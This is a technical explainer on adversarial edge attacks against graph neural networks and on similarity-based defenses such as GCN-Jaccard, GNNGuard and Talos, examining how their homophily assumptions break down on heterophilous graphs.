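# Homophily assumptions in graph neural network defenses and how they fail on heterophilous graphs

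## Graph neural networks, edge attacks and homophily

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data structured as a network of nodes and edges, such as papers linked by citations or people linked by friendship. Its most common task is node classification, predicting the class labels of nodes, such as the topics of papers, when only a few labels are known. Every node has a list of numbers called its features (for a paper, which words occur in it). GNNs classify nodes well because they blend each node's features with those of its neighbors. This blending also makes them vulnerable, because an attacker who adds a few false edges may change the prediction for a node without changing its features.

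Many defenses against such attacks rely on homophily, the tendency of edges to join nodes of the same kind. A similarity-based defense compares the two nodes joined by each edge and deletes or down-weights the edge if they look too different. For this to work, attack edges have to join dissimilar nodes, genuine edges have to join similar ones, and the model has to perform well enough without the genuine edges that the defense deletes by mistake. These conditions seem reasonable for a network of scientific papers but may not hold for other networks. In *A survey on learning from graphs with heterophily*, Gong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give the example of bots on a social network, which tend to link to human users rather than to other bots.

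### One layer of a graph convolutional network

Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the model on which most of this literature builds, the graph convolutional network (GCN). One layer of it computes

$$H' = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H\,W\right)$$

Here H is a table with one row of numbers per node; in the first layer these are the node's features. The matrix Ã has a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere, plus 1s along the diagonal, so that every node counts as its own neighbor. D̃ holds each node's number of neighbors, itself included. W is a matrix of weights that training adjusts, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero. For a single node i the formula comes down to

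$$h_i' = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}\, h_j W\Big)$$

where j runs over i and its neighbors, and d counts neighbors in the same way as D̃. Apart from the exact weights, this is an average over the neighborhood.

Suppose a graph neural network averages one feature, the share of machine-learning vocabulary, over each paper and its neighbors in a citation graph. It classifies a paper as machine learning if the average is above 0.5 and as biology otherwise. A machine-learning paper with the value 0.6 cites two others with 0.8 and 1.0, so its average is (0.6 + 0.8 + 1.0) / 3 = 0.8. If an attacker adds an edge to a biology paper with value 0, the average falls to 2.4 / 4 = 0.6. A second such edge lowers it to 2.4 / 5 = 0.48, and the network misclassifies the paper as biology although its text hasn't changed.

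A new neighbor with value x moves an average m over n values by (x − m) / (n + 1). An attacker therefore changes the average most with each edge by linking the target to a node that looks very different from its present neighborhood. The idea of looking for edges between dissimilar nodes comes from this. Nodes with many neighbors are harder to move. If eleven values average 0.8, one added zero only lowers the average to 0.73. GCNs usually stack two layers, and the second layer averages the averages, so a false edge two steps away from a node can also affect it.

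### Attacks on edges

An evasion attack changes the graph after training, while the model's weights stay fixed, whereas a poisoning attack changes it before training, so the model learns from corrupted data. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, consider poisoning more realistic for node classification, because the nodes to be classified are already in the graph during training and the owner would normally retrain after the graph changes.

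A targeted attack tries to change the prediction for one chosen node, while an untargeted attack tries to lower accuracy across the whole graph. Both have a budget, which is the maximum number of changes allowed. Often the attacker cannot see the model and uses a transferred attack, training a substitute model and computing harmful edges on it in the hope that they also harm the real one. An adaptive attack optimizes its edges against the defense itself.

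Two attacks appear in nearly every experiment. Nettack, introduced in 2018, targets individual nodes. It uses a simplified GCN as a substitute for the model under attack and looks for the edge and feature changes that most raise a wrong class's score relative to that of the node's original class. It keeps the graph's distribution of neighbor counts close to the original to make the changes hard to notice. It can alter the target's own edges (a direct attack) or only those of other nodes (an influencer attack).

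*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) presents Metattack, an untargeted poisoning attack. Metattack treats the graph as a hyperparameter. It calculates how each possible edge change would affect the model's loss after training, makes the most damaging change, and repeats until the budget runs out.

Nettack and Metattack are old by the standards of the field but still in use. For example, *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) includes Nettack among the attacks it compares. The budgets in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2022) are typical: Nettack could make as many changes as the target node has neighbors, and Metattack could make changes equal to 20% of the number of edges in the graph. On Cora, a citation network and the field's standard test graph, 20% is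 about a thousand edges.

### The homophily ratio

The homophily ratio h is the share of a graph's edges that join two nodes of the same class. In a graph of six papers, suppose a, b and c are about machine learning, d, e and f are about biology, and the edges are a–b, b–c, c–d, d–e and e–f. Four of the five edges join papers of the same class, so h = 4/5 = 0.8. If an attacker adds the edge a–f, h drops to 4/6, or about 0.67.

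The homophily ratio h is hard to interpret without the number of classes, C. If the classes were equally large and edges formed regardless of class, a fraction 1/C of the edges would still join nodes of the same class by chance. The table compares the ratios that Zhu and colleagues report for four graphs with this chance level. Their Snap Patents graph is a sample of a much larger patent network.

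| Graph | Nodes and edges | Classes | h | Chance level 1/C | Rescaled h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | papers, citations | 7 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.77 |
| Citeseer | papers, citations | 6 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| FB100 | students, Facebook friendships | 2 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Snap Patents | US patents, citations | 5 | 0.13 | 0.20 | −0.08 |

A homophily ratio of 0.53 would be strongly homophilous in a graph with seven classes, but FB100 has only two, so its 0.53 is about what random edges would give. Zhu and colleagues therefore call such graphs weakly heterophilous. They reserve "heterophilous" for graphs whose ratio is well below 1/C, where C is the number of classes, such as Snap Patents.

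Unequal class sizes make h more misleading. If two classes hold 90% and 10% of the nodes and edges fall at random, h is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, which is higher than Cora's, even though the edges carry no information about class. Gong and colleagues discuss a corrected measure, adjusted homophily, which subtracts the ratio expected by chance, given each class's share of edge ends, and divides the result by one minus the chance ratio. The last column of the table applies this correction, assuming for simplicity that all classes have equal shares of edge ends. An adjusted value of 0 means no preference for same-class neighbors, and FB100 and Snap Patents are both close to 0.

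### Low homophily with useful edges

Edges can be informative even when h is low, which matters a great deal for defenses that delete edges. Kipf and Welling criticized older methods in 2016 for assuming that linked nodes share a label, when an edge might carry other information. Ma, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?*, worked out when a GCN can use such edges.

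Their simplest example has blue nodes with the feature 0 and orange nodes with the feature 1, and every edge joins a blue node to an orange one. So h = 0. Average over the neighbors and each blue node gets 1, each orange node gets 0. The two classes have swapped values and are still perfectly separate. (If a node also counts itself, as in Kipf and Welling's version, a blue node with three neighbors gets 3/4 and an orange one 1/4, which still works. With only one neighbor each, both get 1/2 and the difference is gone.)

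The same thing happens with more classes, as long as each class has its own pattern of neighbors. Ma and colleagues arranged Cora's seven classes in a circle and added edges from each class only to the two classes next to it. A node whose neighbors are half class 1 and half class 6 must then be class 0, because no other class has that mix. As they added more of these edges, h fell from 0.81 to 0.25. The GCN's accuracy first dropped, while the new edges obscured the original pattern, and then recovered to 86%, higher than on the original Cora. When they picked the other class at random for each new edge, accuracy kept falling. The two graphs can have the same h, but the neighbors' classes help predict a node's class only in the first. A defense that deleted every cross-class edge from the circular version of Cora would remove the edges that raised accuracy to 86%.

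For two equally large classes they also have a theorem. Let p be the probability of an edge between two nodes of the same class and q the probability between nodes of different classes, and let the features scatter normally around a class mean. Averaging over neighbors does two things: it pulls the class means together by the factor |p − q| / (p + q), and it shrinks the random scatter by the square root of the number of neighbors. The second effect wins, and a linear classifier makes fewer mistakes after averaging than before, if

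$$\text{number of neighbors} > \left(\frac{p+q}{p-q}\right)^2$$

Swapping p and q does not change the threshold. If either is nine times the other, the threshold is (10/8)² ≈ 1.56, so any node with at least two neighbors benefits. (The paper prints 1.23, but its conclusion still holds.) Strong heterophily is therefore as good as strong homophily, and the worst results come when p and q are nearly equal.

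FB100 lies in that middle. With two classes and an h of 0.531, its threshold would be about 260 neighbors, and its nodes have about 78 on average. This suggests that plain averaging should not help much here, though the estimate is rough because the real graph surely departs from the theorem's assumptions.

### The features-only baseline

Comparing a GCN with a model that ignores edges shows how much a graph's edges help classification. The usual model for this comparison is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that classifies each node from its own features. On Cora, Kipf and Welling measured 55.1% accuracy for the MLP and 81.5% for the GCN, a gain of 26 points from using the edges. On the unattacked FB100 graph, Zhu and colleagues measured 56.6% for the MLP and 54.2% for the GCN, in line with the rough guide above. On Snap Patents, the GCN was ahead by less than half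 a point.

Ma and colleagues found mixed results on other graphs with low homophily. The GCN did worse than the MLP on four of them. It did better on two networks of Wikipedia pages, by about 20 points on Chameleon and 23 on Squirrel. However, both contain duplicate nodes that leak information between training and test data, so those two results are weak evidence. The experiment with added edges on Cora is better evidence that cross-class edges can help.

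The baseline is also useful under attack. Edge attacks cannot affect a model that doesn't use edges, so the graph's owner can always get the baseline's accuracy by discarding the edges. Zügner and Günnemann reported in 2019 that Metattack can push a GNN below a baseline of this kind, and the figures below from Zhu and colleagues show by how much. The Nettack columns cover only the attacked nodes, while the Metattack columns cover the whole test set. Both attacks took place before training.

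| | Cora, Nettack | Citeseer, Nettack | Cora, Metattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, no attack | 82.8% | 72.8% | 83.1% |
| GCN, attacked | 18.3% | 20.6% | 32.0% |
| MLP | 64.4% | 70.6% | 64.6% |

A defense needs to be compared with an MLP, which ignores edges, as well as with an undefended GCN. On those Cora targets under Nettack, a new defense that kept 60% accuracy would far exceed the undefended GCN's 18% but fall short of the 64% obtained by deleting every edge. On Citeseer, the MLP beat every GNN that Zhu and colleagues tested under Nettack, including those with built-in defenses. The comparison matters even more for defenses that delete edges, because one that deletes nearly all of them is more or less an MLP and has the robustness of one.

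The MLP baseline has to come from the same experiment as the defense. Kipf and Welling's MLP scored 55% on Cora and Zhu and colleagues' scored 65%. One obvious difference is that the former trained on about 5% of the nodes and the latter on 10%. An MLP is also immune only to edge attacks. Nettack can alter features too, although Zhu and colleagues kept them fixed.

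## GCN-Jaccard and GNNGuard: removing edges between dissimilar nodes

The best-known similarity-based defenses came from a study of how attackers change a graph. In *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) ran four attacks against a GCN, including Nettack and one they had developed, and examined which changes caused the damage. Changing edges worked better than changing features, and the attacks added edges more often than they removed them. Most of the added edges joined the target to nodes with different features and labels. In later tests by Zhu and colleagues, nearly all of Nettack's effective changes were also edge additions.

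One target was node 200 in Cora-ML, a version of the Cora citation graph. It had three neighbors. Nettack removed its edge to a paper with similar vocabulary and added edges to two papers that had no words in common with it. Wu and colleagues also allowed Nettack to change words, but it changed none. According to them, this is because a new edge shifts every feature in the neighborhood average at once, while a changed word shifts only one.

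Wu and colleagues then tried a defense on a single node. A GCN trained on the attacked graph misclassified the node with 0.998 confidence. When they let the model learn edge weights during training and changed nothing else, it classified the node correctly with 0.912 confidence. The model had learned low weights for most of the edges between nodes with little in common. For this node, every edge with zero similarity came from the attacker. The researchers concluded that the learning was unnecessary and they could just delete such edges.

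### GCN-Jaccard

The resulting defense, GCN-Jaccard, compares the words of the two papers at the ends of each edge with the Jaccard index:

$$J_{u,v} = \frac{M_{11}}{M_{01} + M_{10} + M_{11}}$$

M₁₁ is the number of words that occur in both papers, and M₀₁ and M₁₀ count the words that occur in only one of them. Words missing from both papers don't count. Before training, the defense computes J for every edge and deletes the edge if

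$$J_{u,v} \le \varepsilon$$

An ordinary GCN then trains on the remaining graph. Wu and colleagues set ε to 0 in their tests, so they deleted only edges between papers with no words in common. Later users often set it higher. Lei, Yi and colleagues (2025) chose among 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1 when they compared defenses on graphs whose nodes carry text, in *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning*. Even genuine neighbors can have low scores. Nettack removed an edge from node 200 because the two papers were similar, yet their J was only 0.113. For features that are not binary, researchers usually use cosine similarity instead, as in the experiments of *GANI* (2022), a paper on attacks that add new nodes.

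Wu and colleagues tested the defense on Cora-ML and Citeseer. On the unattacked graphs, accuracy went from 80.9% to 80.7% on Cora-ML and from 69.5% to 69.6% on Citeseer, after they excluded runs with accuracy below 75% and 65%, respectively, as outliers. They then attacked 40 nodes in each graph. Without the defense, the GCN classified at most 5% of them correctly under any of the attacks. With it, the GCN classified 60% to 78% correctly on Cora-ML and 78% to 83% on Citeseer. They also attacked a network of political blogs but left it out of the defense tests because its nodes have no features to compare.

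These are large gains, but none of the four attacks was adapted to the defense. An adaptive attack on GCN-Jaccard needs hardly any extra design. The attacker in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) uses the same gradient-based search as before. An edge that the rule would delete has no effect on the model's output, so the search selects edges that the rule keeps.

GCN-Jaccard nevertheless became a standard baseline. The *DeepRobust* library (2020) includes it, and *AHSG* (2024) evaluates a newer attack against it and other defenses.

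### GNNGuard

GCN-Jaccard judges each edge once, from the raw features. Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGuard*, proposed a defense that judges the edges again in every layer and fits into almost any GNN. It starts with the cosine similarity between the two ends of an edge:

$$s_{uv} = \frac{h_u \cdot h_v}{\|h_u\|\,\|h_v\|}$$

Here h_u is the vector representing node u in the current layer. In the first layer it is the node's feature vector, and in later layers it already contains information from the node's neighbors.

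GNNGuard then turns the similarities into weights:

$$\alpha_{uv} = \frac{s_{uv}}{\sum_{w} s_{uw}} \cdot \frac{N_u}{N_u+1}, \qquad \alpha_{uu} = \frac{1}{N_u+1}$$

The sum runs over u's neighbors, and N_u is the number of neighbors whose similarity to u is not zero. The weights of a node and its neighbors add up to 1, so only relative similarity matters. Five neighbors that each have a similarity of 0.1 get the same weights as five that each have a similarity of 0.9.

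Next comes pruning. An edge has two weights, one from each end, and these can differ because the two nodes have different neighbors. GNNGuard combines them using learned parameters W and a function σ that gives a number between 0 and 1. It drops the edge from the layer if that number is below a threshold P₀, which Zhang and Zitnik set to 0.5:

$$\hat\alpha_{uv} = \begin{cases} \alpha_{uv} & \text{if } \sigma([\alpha_{uv}, \alpha_{vu}]\,W) \ge P_0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

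Training can become unstable if many edges vanish between one layer and the next. The last step therefore mixes in the weights from the previous layer, k − 1:

$$\omega_{uv}^{k} = \beta\,\omega_{uv}^{k-1} + (1-\beta)\,\hat\alpha_{uv}^{k}$$

Zhang and Zitnik call this the layer-wise graph memory. The model learns β, which lies between 0 and 1 and is 0 in the first layer. An edge kept in the first layer but pruned in the second retains a fraction β of its first-layer weight. The GNN then multiplies each neighbor's contribution by ω and is otherwise unchanged.

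An ablation in the GNNGuard paper measured what each part of the defense contributes when a GCN is attacked on ogbn-arxiv, a citation network of computer science papers. Accuracy on the attacked nodes was 23.5% without a defense, 35.0% with GNNGuard but no pruning, 40.5% with pruning but no memory, and 42.5% with the full defense. The similarity weights and pruning therefore account for most of the improvement.

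The GNNGuard paper tested the full defense on Cora, Citeseer, ogbn-arxiv and a human protein network where the task is to predict related diseases, and classed all four as homophilous. The table gives a GCN's accuracy on the attacked nodes when a direct Nettack attack alters the graph before training.

| Graph | No defense | GCN-Jaccard | GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 25.0% | 52.5% | 70.5% |
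| Citeseer | 17.5% | 43.5% | 72.0% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 23.5% | 30.5% | 42.5% |
| Disease proteins | 21.5% | 34.0% | 43.0% |

GNNGuard clearly beats GCN-Jaccard here, but Zhang and Zitnik's claim that it restores accuracy to about the level before the attack is too generous. Their "no attack" figure on Cora, 82.6%, is the accuracy over the whole test set. The 40 attacked nodes had all been classified correctly beforehand, so their accuracy started near 100%. The same mismatch explains how one defended model could score 84.5% on Citeseer under an influencer attack but 72.5% without an attack. The paper also has no features-only baseline, so it's unclear whether the 43% on the last two graphs is better than a model would get without the edges.

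Under Metattack, GNNGuard's benefit grows with the size of the attack. On Cora, it raised a GCN's accuracy from 77.1% to 77.6% when the attacker changed 5% of the edges, and from 53.1% to 72.9% at 25%. Without an attack, accuracy with GNNGuard stayed within two points of the undefended model's on all four graphs tested.

### The three premises

People usually group the three conditions for a similarity-based defense together as "the homophily assumption", but each can fail separately. The conditions concern node features, whereas the homophily ratio h is calculated from class labels. A defense has to use features because most of the labels are unknown.

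A third defense makes the same bet inside the training loss. Pro-GNN, which Jin and colleagues published in 2020, learns a cleaned graph S together with the GNN and discourages edges between dissimilar nodes by adding a multiple of the feature-smoothness term

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}\left\lVert \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{d_i}} - \frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j}} \right\rVert^2,$$

where S_ij is the learned weight of the edge between i and j, x_i is node i's features and d_i is the sum of its edge weights.

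| Step | Attack edges join dissimilar nodes | Genuine edges join similar nodes | Deleted genuine edges are not missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN-Jaccard, deleting edges with J ≤ ε | needed to catch the attack | needed to spare the rest | |
| GCN-Jaccard, training on the remaining graph | | | needed |
| GNNGuard, similarity and normalization | needed to shrink the attacker's influence | needed to keep the neighbors' influence | needed in part, since dissimilar neighbors lose weight |
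| GNNGuard, pruning | needed | needed | needed |
| GNNGuard, memory | | | softened, since pruned edges can keep some weight |
| Pro-GNN, smoothness term | needed | needed | needed, since genuine edges can lose weight too |

Wu and colleagues had evidence for all three, though only from citation networks. Attackers linked dissimilar nodes, few genuine edges had zero similarity, and deleting those edges barely changed accuracy. But if nearly all genuine edges join similar nodes, the defense deletes few of them and accuracy should change little, so the last result doesn't show what happens when the defense deletes many.

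### The same threshold on two graphs

Suppose every node has ten words and the defense deletes edges with J ≤ 0.1. Two nodes that share m words have J = m / (20 − m), so the defense keeps an edge between them only if they share at least two words. For simplicity, assume the model classifies a node only from the average over its neighbors.

The first graph is a citation network, and the target is a machine-learning paper. The model counts machine-learning words, and an average above 5 means the paper is about machine learning. The second graph is a marketplace whose edges are sales between sellers and buyers. The target is a seller, and the model counts words typical of sellers. Because sellers deal with buyers, an average *below* 5 means the node is a seller. In both graphs the target has five genuine neighbors and the attacker adds one edge.

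| Edge | Citations: machine-learning words | Shared words | J | Marketplace: seller words | Shared words | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine 1 | 6 | 5 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Genuine 2 | 6 | 4 | 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Genuine 3 | 5 | 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Genuine 4 | 6 | 3 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Genuine 5 | 5 | 2 | 0.11 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Attack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.25 |

In the citation network, the average over the genuine neighbors is 28 / 5 = 5.6. The attack edge lowers it to 28 / 6 = 4.7, and the model misclassifies the paper. GCN-Jaccard deletes the attack edge and keeps the other five, so the average returns to 5.6.

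In the marketplace, the genuine average is 5 / 5 = 1. The attacker links the target to another seller, which raises the average to 15 / 6 = 2.5. This is still below 5, so the attack fails without the defense. The defense removes all five genuine edges, because their J is below 0.1, but keeps the attack edge. The average becomes 10 and the model classifies the seller as a buyer, so the attack now succeeds.

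GNNGuard does no better. With ten words per node, the cosine similarity of raw features is the number of shared words divided by ten. In the citation network, the attack edge has a similarity of 0 and gets no weight. In the marketplace, the genuine edges have similarities of 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0 and 0.1, and the attack edge has 0.4. The attack edge therefore gets 0.4 / 0.7 = 57% of the weight given to neighbors, which makes the weighted average 6.3 and the model wrong even before any pruning.

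An attacker could also have picked a node that shares no words with the seller. GCN-Jaccard would then delete all six edges and leave the model with only the seller's words, as in the features-only baseline.

### GNNGuard's test on heterophilous graphs

Zhang and Zitnik were aware of this problem and describe GNNGuard as the first defense to succeed on heterophilous graphs. For these graphs, they replace the features h_u and h_v in the cosine similarity with counts of the small patterns around each node, such as the triangles and stars it belongs to. Two nodes then count as similar if they play similar roles in the network, whatever their features are.

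The evidence for this is one experiment on synthetic graphs. Each graph had 1,000 nodes arranged in cycles with small house-shaped groups attached. The nodes had no features, only a list of 73 pattern counts, and the six classes were the nodes' structural roles. Under a direct Nettack attack, a GCN's accuracy fell from 83.4% to 38.5%, and GNNGuard raised it to 71.5%. Another defense, which simplifies the whole graph, reached 59.5%. GCN-Jaccard could not be tested because there were no features to compare.

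It is hard to learn much about real heterophilous graphs from these synthetic ones. Their classes were defined by the same property that the defense compares, so the similarity measure could hardly have been better suited to the task. Zhang and Zitnik also describe the graphs they have in mind as ones where connected nodes can have different features but similar structural roles. If roles are also the classes, edges between nodes with similar roles mostly stay within a class, which is homophily in the usual sense. The paper doesn't report h for the synthetic graphs. Although the defense measures similarity differently, it still needs genuine edges to join similar nodes.

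An attacker can also manipulate a similarity measure based on counts of the triangles and stars around each node. Changing edges does not alter a node's features, but adding edges around it changes these counts.

Later users of GNNGuard mostly computed similarity from node features. Lei and colleagues describe it as a threshold filter and tuned the threshold on text-feature similarity between 0.3 and 0.7. Zhu and colleagues mention both features and structural embeddings in their description of the method. In their tests on FB100, GNNGuard classified fewer than 1% of the attacked nodes correctly.

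Some work compares nodes' structural roles to improve ordinary accuracy. *Structure-Guided Input Graph for GNNs facing Heterophily* (2024) builds new graphs that link nodes with similar structure, then trains a GNN on these together with the original. The new graphs were smoother than one linking nodes with similar features on Actor, Chameleon and Squirrel, three common heterophilous test graphs, but less smooth on three small networks of university web pages. A follow-up, *Adapting to Heterophilic Graph Data with Structure-Guided Neighbor Discovery* (2025), reports that real graphs are often homophilous in structural attributes. This finding supports Zhang and Zitnik's idea on real data, but neither paper proposes comparing structural roles as a defense against attacks.

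### Who pays in a homophilous graph

Even on a graph like Cora, these defenses don't harm all nodes equally. Cora's h is 0.80, so about a thousand of its 5,069 edges join papers of different classes. Because h is an average, it doesn't show where those edges are. In a graph of 100 nodes with five neighbors each, if a fifth of the edges join different classes, every node might have one neighbor from another class, or 20 nodes might have only such neighbors while the other 80 have none.

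In the first case, a similarity-based defense removes at most one of each node's five or so edges. In the second, it may remove every edge of the 20 unusual nodes, and the model then has to classify them from their own features. An example of such a node is a paper that applies methods from one field to a problem in another and mostly cites work whose vocabulary it doesn't share. If the paper's own words are ambiguous, the model has no neighbors left to help classify it.

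Deleting edges can also help a node surrounded by nodes of other classes. A GCN trained on a homophilous graph learns to expect same-class neighbors, so such neighbors pull the prediction toward the wrong class. Wu and colleagues found that removing very dissimilar neighbors sometimes improved predictions. Whether deletion helps or harms an unusual node depends on how well its own features indicate its class and on whether its neighbors' classes form a pattern the model can use.

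A small drop in overall accuracy can mean a large drop for a few nodes. If 5% of nodes lose 20 points of accuracy, the average falls by one point, about the same as the 0.9-point drop from adding GNNGuard to a GCN on unattacked Cora. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Zhang and Zitnik report accuracy separately for nodes whose neighbors mostly belong to other classes. That accuracy matters more than the average to anyone who cares about particular nodes, such as accounts that a platform might ban.

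### Talos and spectral pruning

The premises are still in use. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Talos*, extend GCN-Jaccard, and the Wu among them is the lead author of the 2019 paper. They argue that the original looks too narrowly at single edges and can miss influencer attacks, which leave the target's own edges alone. Their defense scores the whole graph by a global homophily index:

$$\text{Hom} = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \alpha^k \langle A^k, J\rangle = \langle (I-\alpha A)^{-1}, J\rangle$$

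A is the adjacency matrix, and A^k counts the walks of length k between each pair of nodes. J holds the Jaccard similarity of every pair, and the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and summing the products. The number α is small enough for the sum to converge and makes long walks count less than short ones. The index is therefore high when similar nodes have many short walks between them.

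Talos deletes the edges that contribute least to the index. If M = (I − αA)⁻¹, the contribution of the edge between k and l is roughly proportional to the (k, l) entry of MJM. This amounts to comparing the nodes near k with the nodes near l, with the nearest nodes weighted most. Talos computes these scores once, deletes the n lowest-scoring edges, and trains a normal GNN.

The table gives some of their results under Metattack. The percentages at the top are the share of edges changed.

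| | Cora, clean | Cora, 5% | Cora, 25% | Photo, clean | Photo, 5% | Photo, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 83.1% | 79.4% | 52.4% | 93.8% | 90.2% | 57.7% |
| GCN-Jaccard | 80.9% | 79.3% | 61.0% | 93.1% | 92.3% | 79.7% |
| GNNGuard | 76.6% | 75.0% | 65.8% | 93.2% | 88.7% | 66.2% |
| Talos | 82.7% | 80.8% | 65.3% | 93.6% | 92.2% | 87.0% |

Talos is strong on Photo, a network of products that customers buy together. On Cora it is about level with GNNGuard under the heaviest attack and loses far less accuracy on the clean graph. The older defenses look worse here than in their own papers. GNNGuard lowered accuracy on clean Cora by 6.5 points, compared with 0.9 in Zhang and Zitnik's tests and about 3 in Zhu and colleagues' figures, and a GCN with no defense beat it under a 5% attack. The settings differ between the three papers, but an owner who isn't sure an attack will happen should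 take the loss seriously.

Li and colleagues also measured how well the Jaccard index separates attack edges from genuine ones, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic. This is the largest gap, over all thresholds, between the share of attack edges below the threshold and the share of genuine edges below it. On Cora it was 0.46, so a threshold that catches 60% of the attack edges must also delete at least 14% of the genuine ones. Talos's score raised the statistic to 0.66, which is still far from clean separation, even though Cora is one of the most homophilous graphs in the field.

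The Talos paper tests its method on the citation networks Cora and Pubmed, on Photo, and on a similar network of computer products. All four are homophilous, so the results can't show whether Talos works on heterophilous graphs. The paper also computes Metattack against a plain GCN, not Talos, although it cites adaptive attacks as a reason for building Talos.

*Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses* (Wang, 2025) uses a similar rule but compares learned representations instead of raw features. The method trains a GNN and builds a second graph that links each node to the nodes with the most similar learned representations. A spectral calculation, which uses eigenvectors of matrices built from the two graphs, then gives high scores to edges of the original graph whose ends are far apart in the second one. The defense deletes the 20% of edges with the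 highest scores. It therefore still assumes that a good edge joins nodes with similar learned representations.

In the December 2025 paper, Wang reports results only for a GCN on Citeseer. Pruning lowered clean accuracy from 68.4% to 66.2%. He then added up to 678 cross-class edges, about 15% of the number already in the graph, without retraining. The pruned model stayed at about 66%, while the unpruned one fell to 66.2% under the strongest attack. Pruning therefore lowered accuracy as much as that attack did, and the pruned model finished only 0.1 points ahead. The result is even weaker because Wang reports the best test accuracy over 200 rounds of training and has no features-only baseline.

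### Which features to compare

Most tests of these defenses measure the similarity between nodes using simple word counts. To see whether this limits the defenses, Lei and colleagues ran a range of defenses on ten graphs from four domains, including citations, social networks and online shopping, and represented the nodes' text in several ways. GNNGuard ranked low with word counts, but it was among the best defenses against edges added after training when the text was represented using RoBERTa or MiniLM, two language models that take context into account.

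This is because these models separate same-class and cross-class edges better. Word counts miss that two papers are about the same topic if they use different terms. However, Lei and colleagues computed the attacks on a GCN that used word counts, so the attacker and defender measured similarity differently. An attacker who used the defender's text model might do better.

The improvement also has limits. On their version of Photo, the best text representation could filter out 80% of the cross-class edges only by also removing 60% of the same-class edges. Suppose such a graph has 1,000 edges and an h of 0.8. The filter would remove 160 of the 200 cross-class edges and 480 of the 800 same-class edges, or three same-class edges for every cross-class edge. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much losing those same-class edges hurts the model's performance.

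Lei and colleagues therefore propose using two thresholds. During training, when the owner can often trust the data, they use a lenient threshold, with a weight of 0.7 on keeping same-class edges and 0.3 on removing cross-class ones. At test time they use a stricter threshold that weights the two equally. They call this version Guardual, and it was the best of the GNN defenses against edge attacks made after training.

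However, relying more on text also makes a defense more vulnerable to attacks on the text. When Lei and colleagues replaced the text of 40% of the test nodes with text written by a language model, GNNGuard's performance dropped sharply, while a plain GCN's dropped much less. A defense that uses a node's text to decide which neighbors to trust will pick the wrong neighbors if the attacker can rewrite the text.

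## Do attacks always lower homophily? A theorem about node degrees

In 2019, the evidence for the first premise, that attack edges join dissimilar nodes, came from observing attacks on citation networks. In 2022, Zhu and colleagues proved that on a homophilous graph, any single edge change that harms a node's classification also lowers the homophily ratio h. On a heterophilous graph, a harmful change can raise or lower h, depending on how many neighbors the edge's two nodes have. The proof uses a very simple network, which makes the reason for the result easy to see but leaves open how much carries over to real graphs.

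### The simplified network

Suppose there are C classes and the features of each node v are a noisy copy of its label:

$$x_v = p\cdot \text{onehot}(y_v) + \frac{1-p}{C}\cdot \mathbf{1}$$

Here onehot(y_v) is a list of C numbers with a 1 in the position of v's class and 0 elsewhere, **1** is a list of C ones, and p controls how clearly the features show the class. With five classes and p = 0.5, a node of the first class has the features (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). A share h of each node's neighbors belongs to the node's own class, and the rest are split equally among the other classes. The target and its neighbors have d neighbors each.

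The network has two layers, each averaging a node with its neighbors, and omits the nonlinear function σ. Because all neighborhoods have the same makeup, training can find weights that give the right class a score of 1 and every other class a score of 0.

The attacker then adds or removes one edge between the target and another node, the partner (Zhu and colleagues call it the gambit node). The partner has d_a neighbors, and the network classifies it correctly. The weights stay fixed, so this is an evasion attack. The attack loss is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right class. It starts at −1, and the network misclassifies the target once the loss is above 0. In the theorems, an attack is effective if it raises the loss at all, even if the prediction stays the same.

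### Homophilous graphs

The proof depends on how much of a node's class is still visible after averaging. A node with n neighbors averages n + 1 sets of features, including its own. The share of its own class in this average exceeds the share of any other class by

$$s(n) = \frac{C-1+n(hC-1)}{(C-1)(n+1)}$$

With five classes, ten neighbors and h = 0.8, the average covers eleven nodes, including the node itself. Nine belong to the node's own class, and each of the other four classes has an expected 0.5 nodes. The gap is therefore (9 − 0.5) / 11 ≈ 0.77.

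A new partner affects the target in two ways. The target's first-layer average now includes the partner's features, and the target keeps a share 1/(d + 1) of that average in the second layer because it counts itself. The second layer also brings in the partner's own first-layer average, which describes the partner's neighborhood. The long expression in the paper's proof reduces to the sum of these two effects, times a positive factor:

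$$T = \frac{1}{d+1} + s(d_a)$$

If T is positive, the new edge moves the target toward the partner's class, which does harm if the two nodes belong to different classes. If T is negative, the edge moves the target away from the partner's class, which does harm if they belong to the same class. Removing an edge has the opposite effect.

If h is at least 1/C, then hC − 1 is not negative, so s(d_a) and T are positive for every partner. This gives the first part of Theorem 1 in Zhu and colleagues' paper, which states that in this case the attack loss increases only when the attacker removes a same-class edge or adds a cross-class edge. FB100 has two classes and an h of 0.531, so this result also covers it, although the paper groups it with the heterophilous graphs.

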